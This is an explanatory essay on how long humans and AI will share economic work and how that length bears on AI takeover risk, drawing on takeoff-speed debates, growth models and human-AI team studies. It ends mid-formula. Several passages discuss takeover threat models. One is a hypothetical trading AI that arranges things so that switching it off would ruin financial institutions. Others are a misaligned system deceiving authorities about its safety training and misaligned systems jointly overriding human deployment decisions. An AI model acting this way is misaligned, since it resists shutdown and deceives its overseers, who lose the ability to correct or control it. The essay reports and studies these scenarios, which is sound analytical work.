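# How long humans and AI will share economic work, and what the length means for AI takeover

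## Three thresholds: useful, powerful and independent of people

The transition period is the time when a large share of what the economy produces requires both human and AI work. It begins when AI systems can do many of the jobs that organisations now pay people to do, and ends when human work no longer adds much to the work of AI systems. Estimates of its length range from months to many decades. Its length affects wages and growth, whether AI systems could take control of the world against people's wishes, and what people could do about it.

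Suppose a company makes water pumps and employs designers, buyers, salespeople, bookkeepers and fitters. At first, AI works as an assistant, drafting quotations and checking drawings, and a person signs off on each one. Later it does most of the designing and buying itself, while people set the targets, handle unusual cases and run the workshop. Later still, it runs the company, including setting prices and making investments, and pays a few people to do what it cannot, such as reaching a seized bearing in an awkward corner or signing where the law requires a human signature. Eventually it needs no human workers.

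This AI became *economically competitive* somewhere between the assistant and the designer, which means that organisations would choose it over a human worker for a wide range of tasks, given its price and quality. Competitiveness alone does not put people out of work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) identifies three premises in the reasoning of people who fear mass unemployment: AI will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade or sooner; employers will adopt it quickly and lay off large numbers of workers; and new jobs will not make up for the lost ones. Economic competitiveness establishes the first premise and gives some reason to believe the second.

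AI is powerful, or *strategically competitive*, if it could contest control of decisive resources and institutions with humans who have the help of whatever AI they still command. This threshold rises as the AI helping humans improves, so a system that could have outmanoeuvred the governments of 2020 might fail against governments with good AI of their own. The pump company might never cross it. In a comment under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. He made an exception for a very fast jump in capability that took most of the world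 by surprise.

A company with no employees still depends on people, because it buys electricity, steel and computer chips from power stations, mills and plants where people work. *Self-sufficient* AI, a term from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, is a population of AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human were gone. Well before then, nearly everyone could lose their human leverage, the influence that people keep because AI systems or their owners still need human work and consent, even if a few thousand technicians remained indispensable. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* is about this nearer danger, that governments and large corporations will stop needing ordinary people, and it calls for stronger democratic institutions before that happens.

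AI could cross these thresholds in a different order. A system might be superb at breaking into computer networks but too erratic to keep a company's books. One reader of *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post in the same reading group, imagined a stock-trading system that had arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful financial institutions. Such a system would not need to be good at human jobs in general. AI systems could also win a contest for control before they are self-sufficient, and would then have to pay or coerce the human power-station crews they still depended on. Or self-sufficiency could come first, with robots running every mine and factory while people, and AI that obeys them, still control the armies.

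Different kinds of work will also change at different times. The essay *Cyborg Periods* divides the history of each domain into a human period, a "cyborg" period in which people and AI do best together, and an AI period in which people no longer add much. Bookkeeping at the pump company might pass through all three while the fitters' work is still in the first. Some domains might skip the cyborg period or never leave it, and even a brief cyborg period could be pivotal in a domain such as AI research.

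### The terms of the dispute

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what people want from it. An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that humans would reject make the most important decisions about the future. The systems might seize this power suddenly, or they might gain it through *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without a coordinated seizure of power.

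*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *superintelligence* are levels of ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as AI that can automate most of the tasks that humans perform. Superintelligence surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or, on a stronger reading, the combined intelligence of humanity. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI with limited effect on the world to AI far more capable than people. Writers choose different start and end points for it, so two people who both predict a five-year takeoff may expect quite different futures.

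Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. This is a much higher bar than strategic competitiveness, because a serious contender can still lose. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off attempts at contact. These examples are less reassuring about AI than about states, because moral and political limits kept the United States from destroying far more than it did in each war, and a misaligned AI system might have no such limits. Mateusz grants that AI could be capable of taking over civilisation and still be unable to reliably give one government victory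 over another.

### Where the dispute began

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about how quickly an intelligent machine could improve itself. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is slang for a very rapid rise. Both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and wanted somebody to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about whether the change would spread across a whole economy or one system would get far ahead of everybody else.

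Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that a large community of builders and users accumulates the small ones slowly.

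Hanson saw a similar pattern in the longer record, and argued that later pioneers kept less of the gain because information leaked more easily than before. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new territory and half through neighbours who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh had an early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world.

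Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong comparisons. Animals did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, with rare exceptions such as the arrival of sex, and scientists have not yet redesigned the human brain. An AI system able to rewrite its own design would use each gain in ability to improve the process that produced it, and he could think of no change as large since the first replicating molecule.

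In their live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson stressed content, the mass of particular things a mind knows how to do. He said few people would leave New York for a better-planned city in the desert, because New York already has so much in it. Yudkowsky stressed architecture, and said that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as humans but play no real part in the economy. Hanson replied that chimpanzees could do a lot of jobs if they were willing to be told what to do. Whether or not he was right about chimpanzees, his point about employment is fair. Employers pay for ability that will follow instructions, and an AI system could be able to do a job but unwilling to follow instructions.

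Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less clearly about speed than retellings tend to suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* has Hanson expecting decades or centuries and Yudkowsky anything from a few hours to a few years. In the original posts, however, Yudkowsky reported that Hanson's own extrapolation from earlier jumps in growth gave a transition of a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to a month. (Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue as before at between a quarter and a half.) Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a rise within a week, and that one lasting two years would do. Their clearest numerical disagreement was about the concentration of power. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful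 at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. So a change could be extremely quick and still leave power spread among many actors.

Hanson expected machine intelligence to arrive first as emulations of human brains, but machine learning produced it sooner, so that part of his picture is outdated.

Bostrom's book of 2014 put the argument into the vocabulary that most later writers use. The comparison at the head of the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014) is with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from AI at the human level to AI radically beyond it. As Grace summarised the chapter in *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He modelled the speed with a ratio:

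rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom expected effort to rise once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. Grace found the case weak. She observed that investors often pour effort into promising projects, but that a project would have to go much further to rival the whole world in supplying its own useful inputs. Bostrom's categories also measure the growth of machine ability, not how long employers would keep hiring people.

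In a 2014 essay, Christiano described the three impacts of machine intelligence that he thought most important. Growth would accelerate, probably by a factor of ten or more. Human wages would fall, probably very far, once machines could do everything a person can do, and if things went well, most people would then live on what they owned. Human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future. He expected these changes to come gradually. Wages would start to fall, unequally, long before everyone became unemployable. People whose work still complemented the machines would earn more for a while, but their number would shrink to zero.

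Christiano illustrated the third impact with PepsiCo. A corporation can pursue ends that no human values for their own sake, but human interests still constrain it because it consists of humans working together under human law. Removing humans from its management, investment and design would remove much of that restraint. Christiano doubted that supervision could replace it, because a few billion people would be trying to manage the equivalent of trillions of knowledge workers. The later stage of the pump company example would then be repeated across an economy, without an attack on anyone. He called this impact more speculative than the other two and probably bad, but also the one that coordination was most likely to prevent.

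By 2018 Christiano had replaced Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual change. His position is moderate, and according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Two theses about the gap

Much of the present dispute is about the gap between AI that is worth employing and AI that could win a contest for power. According to the short-transition thesis, AI good enough to replace workers will soon be good enough to win such a contest. Its defenders rely on the ease of copying software. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* asks the reader to imagine AI as good at AI research as the average researcher at OpenAI. The company could then go from hundreds of experts to tens of millions, an increase of about 100,000 times. If progress speeds up accordingly, the period of shared work becomes too short to give people much protection.

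The long-transition thesis is that people and AI will share economic work for many years. On this view, AI will do some tasks far better than people and others worse, the tasks left to people will limit how much automating the others can achieve, and people will keep some bargaining power while AI grows more capable.

Neither thesis determines whether AI will take over. Among the camps that Amadori and colleagues distinguish, some experts expect AI to replace almost all human labour but not to take over, with people living on as owners and consumers. Others expect the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the rest and keep its AI under control. Christiano, in his essay, expects gradual change but fears it will end in a loss of control.

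The two theses call for different preparations. In a fast rise, researchers would need methods for keeping AI safe before they had any comparable system to test them on, and the first organisation to build such a system would largely determine the outcome. In a slow rise, researchers could experiment with weaker systems and governments would have time to respond, but the outcome would depend on ordinary political and economic competition, which no single actor controls.

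## How to measure the length of the transition

Baumann argues in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that Bostrom's measure of the transition, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, starts too late. Machines became unbeatable at chess while they still lacked common sense, and Baumann expects AI to keep having different strengths and weaknesses from ours. By the time an AI system matches people at every intellectual task, it will be far ahead of them at most of those tasks, so human-level AI in this strict sense comes at the end of the transition.

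Writers have since proposed at least four other measures. Applied to the same events, they can give very different lengths.

### Shares of the economy

Baumann would measure the transition as the time autonomous AI systems take to go from contributing 10% of the world's economic activity to 90%. He counts only systems that in some relevant sense make their own decisions, which excludes ordinary software. Comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90% would show whether the change was speeding up.

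Baumann also distinguishes three kinds of time. Physical time is what a clock measures. Economic time adjusts for growth. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so a transition during which it quadruples lasts 40 years of economic time, however few calendar years pass. Political time adjusts for how fast power shifts among individuals, institutions and values, so ten years of political time contain as much shift as ten average years today. He makes these adjustments because the whole world might be moving faster by then. If everything ran 20 times as fast, as much would happen in two calendar years as happens in 40 now. He finds it plausible that the transition will be quick in physical time but much slower in economic and political time.

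Both adjusted clocks have defects, which he points out. Economic time makes no sense when growth is zero or negative. Political time depends on how power moves. If power drifts back and forth at random, the total shift grows only with the square root of time, so a period four times as long brings only twice the change. Another problem for studying takeover is that courts, parliaments and safety researchers won't necessarily work faster because the economy does, so calendar time may be the relevant measure for them.

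The share is also hard to calculate. When a designer and an AI system produce a pump together, somebody has to decide how much of it to credit to each, though Baumann thinks people can judge this reasonably well. AI could gain a large share without displacing anyone, by doing new work that nobody could do profitably before. A share of output is also a poor guide to how much the economy depends on whoever produces it. If people produce only the last 10%, they might include the power-station crews without whom the other 90% would stop. People would then have far more leverage than their share suggests.

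### Doublings of world output

Christiano's measure, from his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", uses only total world output, so it avoids the problem of who gets credit for the output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster writing for the research group AI Impacts, takes this to mean that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

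Even a slow takeoff is very fast by present standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and Astral Codex Ten puts the current doubling time of the world economy at about 25 years. The word "slow" can mislead in another way too. On Christiano's view, AI weaker than superintelligence transforms the world first, so a "slow" takeoff can bring enormous change sooner than a "fast" one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* discusses this problem and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a written exchange published by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that slow means sooner. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later as well, so counting from the present, their big changes come later.

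Would a gradual improvement in AI pass Christiano's test? *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* doubts it, because an AI sector that starts tiny and outgrows everything else will hardly affect GDP until it is about to dominate. In a comment under that post, Christiano answered with a very simple model. AI is a perfect substitute for people, so

total output = human output + AI output

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of a doubling. Christiano called it more than a doubling because he assumed that human output would also be growing. If human output grows by 3% a year, the total rises by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years.

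Tripling is therefore close to the boundary. More generally, if human output is fixed at 1 and AI output multiplies by *g* each year (with *g* above 2), the first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2). This gives the following figures.

| Yearly multiple of AI output | Total four years before the one-year doubling | Total when it starts | Total when it ends | Growth over the four years before |
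|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.05 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 185% |
| 3 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 12.5% |

At fivefold growth the slow doubling disappears, even with 3% human growth added. At tenfold growth the four years before the explosion add about as much to output as four ordinary years do now. AI output follows a smooth exponential curve in every row, so a takeoff can fail Christiano's test without any jump, simply because the curve is steep.

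In the same model, the transition has the same length in economic time, Baumann's measure, however fast AI output grows, so long as human output stays fixed and simply adds to AI output. If human output is 1, AI's share goes from 10% to 90% when its output rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. That takes four years if AI output triples annually and a little under two if it grows tenfold annually. In both cases total output rises from 1.11 to 10, which is a little over three doublings, or about 63 years of growth at today's pace.

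Christiano expected the real economy to differ from the model. He guessed that AI output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote, but the takeoff should be slowed because people and AI produce more together than they would separately, and because factories and computers take time to build. However, AI labour may go mostly into AI research, which could speed up the takeoff. Progress there would start to accelerate once AI labour matched a few million people, far fewer than the whole human workforce. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, with most of the new estimate on cases near the boundary.

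He also conceded that some ways of valuing output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how much weight they give AI research relative to other mental work. This is a serious weakness, because the measure's attraction was that it needed only one number. Prices create a similar problem, since a huge advance in what machines can do may barely change measured output. Suppose AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket, by cost, ten times cheaper and the rest stay the same price. The same money then buys about 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the money still buys only about twice as many, because the unchanged goods now account for nearly the whole cost.

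The test is also about the order of two events, so it doesn't measure how long the transition lasts. If AI lifted world growth to 15% a year for ten years, the economy would quadruple and people would have a decade to get used to AI. But if output doubled in the following year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition, because no four-year period within the decade would contain a doubling.

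History offers some evidence on whether accelerations are normally smooth. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled without having previously doubled over an interval four times as long, and found only two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. The other case, which is only probable, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the criterion, so it was "slow" in Christiano's sense. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, and there have been few great accelerations. Still, if growth did accelerate this abruptly with farming, a sharp takeoff would have at least one precedent.

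### What AI could do and what people use it for

Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff speeds for the funder Open Philanthropy, measures the transition by AI's ability, from when it could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do 100% of them as well as a human professional. He weights the tasks by their economic value in 2022. One system or many working together could reach the 100% mark. Davidson estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add around $10 trillion a year to world output.

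Davidson distinguishes *capability takeoff*, the growth of what AI could do, from *impact takeoff*, the growth of its actual effect on some part of the world. Impact takeoff depends on what people decide to deploy and on anything that delays deployment. His best guesses were that capability takeoff would take about three years, and that AI that people can trust would take about ten years to go from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

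A short capability takeoff can easily fit inside a long impact takeoff. Suppose the pump company gives AI its first office tasks in 2030 and its last in 2042. Between 2031 and 2034, the AI on the market might go from being able to do a fifth of that office work to all of it. People would still do some of the work until 2042 because a contract protects them, a regulator requires a human signature, or the managers don't yet trust the AI. Anyone watching employment would see a gradual change over twelve years, but the office staff's bargaining position would have weakened much earlier. A strike could have stopped the company in 2030, but by 2035 it might just persuade the managers to switch to AI.

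The transition period ends when human work no longer adds much. For office work, that point is closer to the end of the capability takeoff than to the end of the other takeoff. Davidson's measure covers only cognitive tasks, so it leaves out the fitters' work. AI could score 100% on the measure while people still did all the company's physical work, and the economy as a whole would still be in the transition period.

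The impact of AI could grow faster than its ability. A laboratory might keep its best AI for its own research and release it only once it was superhuman, after which use could grow extremely quickly. Davidson also expected impact to grow faster if the AI is misaligned, because human decisions about deployment would limit its effects until the systems realised that together they could override those decisions. The effects could then be sudden even though ability had been growing steadily for years.

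Davidson's measure depends heavily on which tasks it counts. He thought AI would automate AI research before most other work, so the transition starts earlier if the measure runs from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks alone, and by his estimates it also lasts longer. The 20% threshold is also less informative than it looks, because AI could reach it through special advantages, such as memory and tireless attention, and still be decades from automating the rest. Davidson noted that people may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. Nobody can observe the measure directly, either. Output and employment are recorded, but what AI could readily do has to be tested on realistic work or guessed.

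### One domain at a time

In their essay on cyborg periods, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar define the length of the transition separately for each domain. A domain's cyborg period lasts as long as teams of people and AI do better than either people or AI alone. When they wrote, they thought that programming, trading and visual art were arguably in their cyborg periods, while running a company was still a human domain.

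This is the only one of the four measures that directly tests whether human work improves the result. One way to quantify it is to imagine a client with $1,000 to spend on a project and ask how much should go to people and how much to AI. The cyborg period would be the time when the best split gives a substantial amount to both. This approach also accounts for cost, which the original definition ignores because it compares only performance. Under that definition, a domain is still in its cyborg period if a proofreader can slightly improve an AI system's text, even if no publisher would pay her to do it.

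When a cyborg period ends can depend on whether instructions count as a contribution to the work. However good AI becomes at designing kitchens, the customer still has to say what sort of kitchen she wants. If that counts, the cyborg period for kitchen design may never end. Otherwise, it ends when the AI needs no help beyond the instructions. The periods for separate kinds of work also don't add up to a length for the whole economy. If bookkeeping has a cyborg period of two years and plumbing one of thirty, a meaningful average requires deciding how much each kind of work is worth, which raises the problem of shares of output again.

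### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo has a more basic objection to measures built on world output. He argues that people should care instead about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This may happen over a stretch of time, and it may come well before anything visibly terrible happens. Advances in AI cause both faster growth and the loss of control, but each requires certain abilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who uses growth to time the danger has to show that the two sets of abilities arrive together and that the delays are similar, and Kokotajlo sees little reason to expect either.

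He gives several ways in which humans could lose control before an economic boom. The skills that win political struggles might be easier to build than the skills that run an economy. Cost might also matter, because AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy, but a single system costing a million dollars a day could be worth the money to a political faction. A boom also needs new products, tests and factories, while a misaligned system might need only to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, when many respected people already believed it. Rival states might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would never show up in output.

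Kokotajlo also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test is misleading. In the first, new AI products take years to spread. By the time anybody builds AI that could take control, people have seen many smaller failures and are thoroughly alarmed, but growth has barely changed. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300%, so the transition counts as fast under the test even though people had a long warning. In the second, a government puts a country's computing power into one enormous system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, and people have almost no warning. But it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the transition counts as slow.

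Kokotajlo points to European conquest as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth had roughly doubled between the same two periods. On a compressed timescale, he said, this would resemble American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with the wildest events during the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker support than he had thought. It still shows that world totals can obscure large differences between countries, since growth accelerated first in the conquering countries.

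Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return rather than by GDP: whether there have been smaller failures to learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many groups are at the frontier, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are closer to what matters for preventing a takeover, but they are much harder to score, as he admits. Two people could live through the same five years and disagree about whether the takeoff had been slow.

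In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Regulation was a large part of his reasoning. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time went on getting it to people through the bureaucracy, so faster design would change little. Similarly, the company whose AI ended the world might also have had the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. If output includes what the AI builds after people are gone, it would double within a year, with no four-year doubling before that. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that GDP can measure this transition only if somebody can put a dollar value on what AI systems make for their own purposes once people are gone.

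Christiano's main reply was that earlier systems would have done nearly as well at anything the fatal system could do. If one system could improve itself out of human control in a day, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier. He also expected those earlier systems to earn a lot of money, because factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips all have room for improvement, and he thought it unlikely that every government would block such work. He similarly argued to Kokotajlo that AI products would have development cycles short enough for firms to deploy one generation, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

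That argument gives a reason to expect growth before a loss of control, but growth doesn't measure control. Even if Christiano is right about the order, GDP could be a poor guide to how close a loss of control is if the interval between the two is short or if the growth happens mostly inside AI companies. His test gives useful warning only if the AI that could win a struggle for power comes from the same line of development that is already earning trillions. Yudkowsky thought it could easily come from an odd prototype outside that line, as the first atomic bomb came from one unusual project within military research as a whole.

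Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to bet on their disagreement. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky replied that his view did not rule this out, but that if AI plainly caused the growth, he would agree that events looked much more like Christiano's forecast. They did not agree on any outcome that would count in Yudkowsky's favour early enough for him to collect on the bet. Years of ordinary growth would fit his view, but they would also fit a world in which powerful AI was still far off.

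## When human work still adds something to AI work

The transition lasts as long as people and AI are complements, meaning that adding human work to AI work raises the value of the result by more than the human's work costs. One argument is that this condition can never fail, because a person working with an AI system can accept whatever it proposes. The pair should therefore do at least as well as the AI alone, and better whenever the person has something to add. A reader made this argument about chess in a comment under *Cyborg Periods*, saying that a player with a chess engine can always play the engine's move.

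That is true of somebody who knows when to defer. Suppose an AI system at the pump company makes 1,000 purchasing decisions, and the buyer who supervises it has a better idea in exactly one case. If she overrides it ten times, including in that case, she improves one purchase and makes nine worse. Tomáš Gavenčiak replied to the argument by saying that adding a mind to a system cannot hurt it in an idealised case, but that the human's advice might be much worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time, and it may be hard to tell which cases make up the other 0.1%.

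Even a buyer with perfect judgement has to be paid and takes time. If she spends five minutes on each purchase, 1,000 purchases take her about two working weeks, and the workshop may need the parts sooner.

Gavenčiak's test of splitting $1,000 between people and AI takes such costs into account. In the AI period, moving even one dollar to a person makes the result worse. For the cyborg period, he added the condition that both should still get a share if the price of either changed about tenfold. AI prices can fall quickly, so this condition usefully excludes jobs that people keep only because AI is a little too expensive this year.

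### Centaur chess

Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments open to people, programs, and teams combining the two, known as centaurs. In a centaur, the person and the program analysed the position together, and the person chose the move. Centaurs consistently took first place, even though the best programs were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said it helped to know what their program was bad at.

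Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built a simplified version of such a team to find out where the advantage came from. A program called Maia, trained only on human games, stood in for a strong amateur. Its partner, Leela, had learned only by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. The opponent was a third program, Stockfish. A team's score was its wins plus half its draws, divided by the 1,000 games played.

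When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the score rose to 0.50 at best. A manager trained only on game results, without access to the two proposed moves, scored 0.54. Information about the partners' strengths apparently helped more than extensive chess knowledge. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tested an "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue after each move. It scored 0.80, so the practical managers achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

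Shoresh and Loewenstein then made both Leela and the opponent stronger in three steps. After the first step, both practical managers still beat Leela alone. After the second and third, neither did, but the oracle still gained a lot from Maia. It rarely chose Maia's move, but did so in a few positions where the choice mattered greatly, and the other managers could not find those positions. No humans played in these experiments, and the oracle had information about its opponent that nobody has in a real game. Still, the experiments illustrate Gavenčiak's point that a weaker partner can have knowledge the stronger one lacks long after anyone can make use of it.

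People still dispute when human help stopped mattering in real chess. *Cyborg Periods* puts chess in its AI period. One reader objected that teams reportedly still beat engines at correspondence chess, played slowly by post or online, and asked for clear evidence that the human contribution was negligible. Someone replied that the case for teams rested partly on a 2016 interview, and that engines are hard to compare with teams because they get their ratings in tournaments with equal hardware. The same person guessed that anyone could now replace the human's contribution by buying more computing power. Most games at this level end in draws, so neither side can easily show an advantage. If the guess is right, chess has failed the $1,000 test even if a good player still improves an engine slightly.

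### Experiments on human-AI teams

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in total. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations of individual results.

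On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.23). The second average combines cases where people were better than the AI and the team beat both (*g* = 0.46) with cases where the AI was better and adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments shows the difference because it used the same interface and the same pool of participants for different tasks. Its AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation directly, but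 it fits the chess results.

Judging by these results alone, the cyborg period in each kind of work would end at about the time AI overtook people at it. But more than 95% of the systems studied used only one way of working together, in which the AI gave its view and a person then made the final decision. Just three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. The analysis also left out any task that people or AI could not do alone, which may include some of the most valuable joint work.

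Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found nearly the same pattern. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Teams that divided the work did better on both measures, though the analysis cannot show that dividing it was the cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so the AI it covers is older than the AI now in use.

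Adding a human to AI work can make the results much worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors using the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Fortune (2025) noted that a growing body of research contradicts, in many areas, the common claim that a human using AI, rather than AI itself, will take your job. It also found that a lot depends on how the person and the AI interact.

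Some recent human-AI teams have done better than either partner without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model and a standard planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the model with the algorithm and people with the algorithm. Fortune (2026) reported on a forecasting experiment by Vivienne Ming in which some human-AI teams beat both the best individuals and the best AI models working alone. It barely mattered whether those teams used a leading model or one small enough to run on a phone. The people mattered much more, especially their curiosity and willingness to admit they might be wrong.

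A weaker AI can make a better partner. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, a system trained on information that the person lacks can improve a team's results, because the person no longer counts the same evidence twice. Even when AI is better than people at a task, people can still add something if they know things the AI doesn't and the work is organised to use that knowledge at the right moments. Both conditions become harder to meet as AI improves and gains access to more of what people know.

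### Comparative advantage

Economists often argue that people would still have work even if AI became better than them at every task, because of *comparative advantage*. This is the principle that each worker gains by specialising in the work that requires them to give up the least other work, even if somebody else is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can make 100 technical drawings or write 20 letters in an hour, while a clerk can make one drawing or write two letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI could make five drawings, while the clerk could make only half of one. If the AI's time is limited, it should make drawings and the clerk should write letters. The two letters she writes in an hour would take the AI six minutes, in which it can make ten more drawings.

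This gives her something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee her a living wage. If the company can rent more of the same AI for $5 an hour, the six minutes of AI time that an hour of her work saves are worth 50 cents, so nobody will pay her more than 50 cents an hour. If the rent falls to $1, the most she can earn falls to 10 cents an hour, even though the principle of comparative advantage still holds.

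Economic models give different predictions for overall wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages recover once there is enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills are different, the total wages of the existing population rise, although people in the occupations most exposed to competition may lose. This result assumes that production needs only labour and capital. If it also needs land or another natural resource in fixed supply, wages can fall. They can also fall if better robots attract investment that would otherwise have bought tools for human workers.

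Wages fare better in a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. A person's pay approaches the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce their skills, and total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI. But labour's share of output falls towards zero because output grows much faster than wages. People in this economy may be comfortable, but AI can keep it growing without their work.

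The clerk has little more leverage than her wage suggests, because if she stops work, the company spends only another 50 cents an hour. The same may be true of jobs that survive because customers want a human. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services, and note that spending on horses never approached zero after motor vehicles replaced them. But cities no longer depended on horses for deliveries.

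### Bottlenecks

People have much more leverage when their work is something that production cannot do without. A simple formula shows how much difference this makes:

Y = 1 ÷ (a/X + (1 − a)/H)

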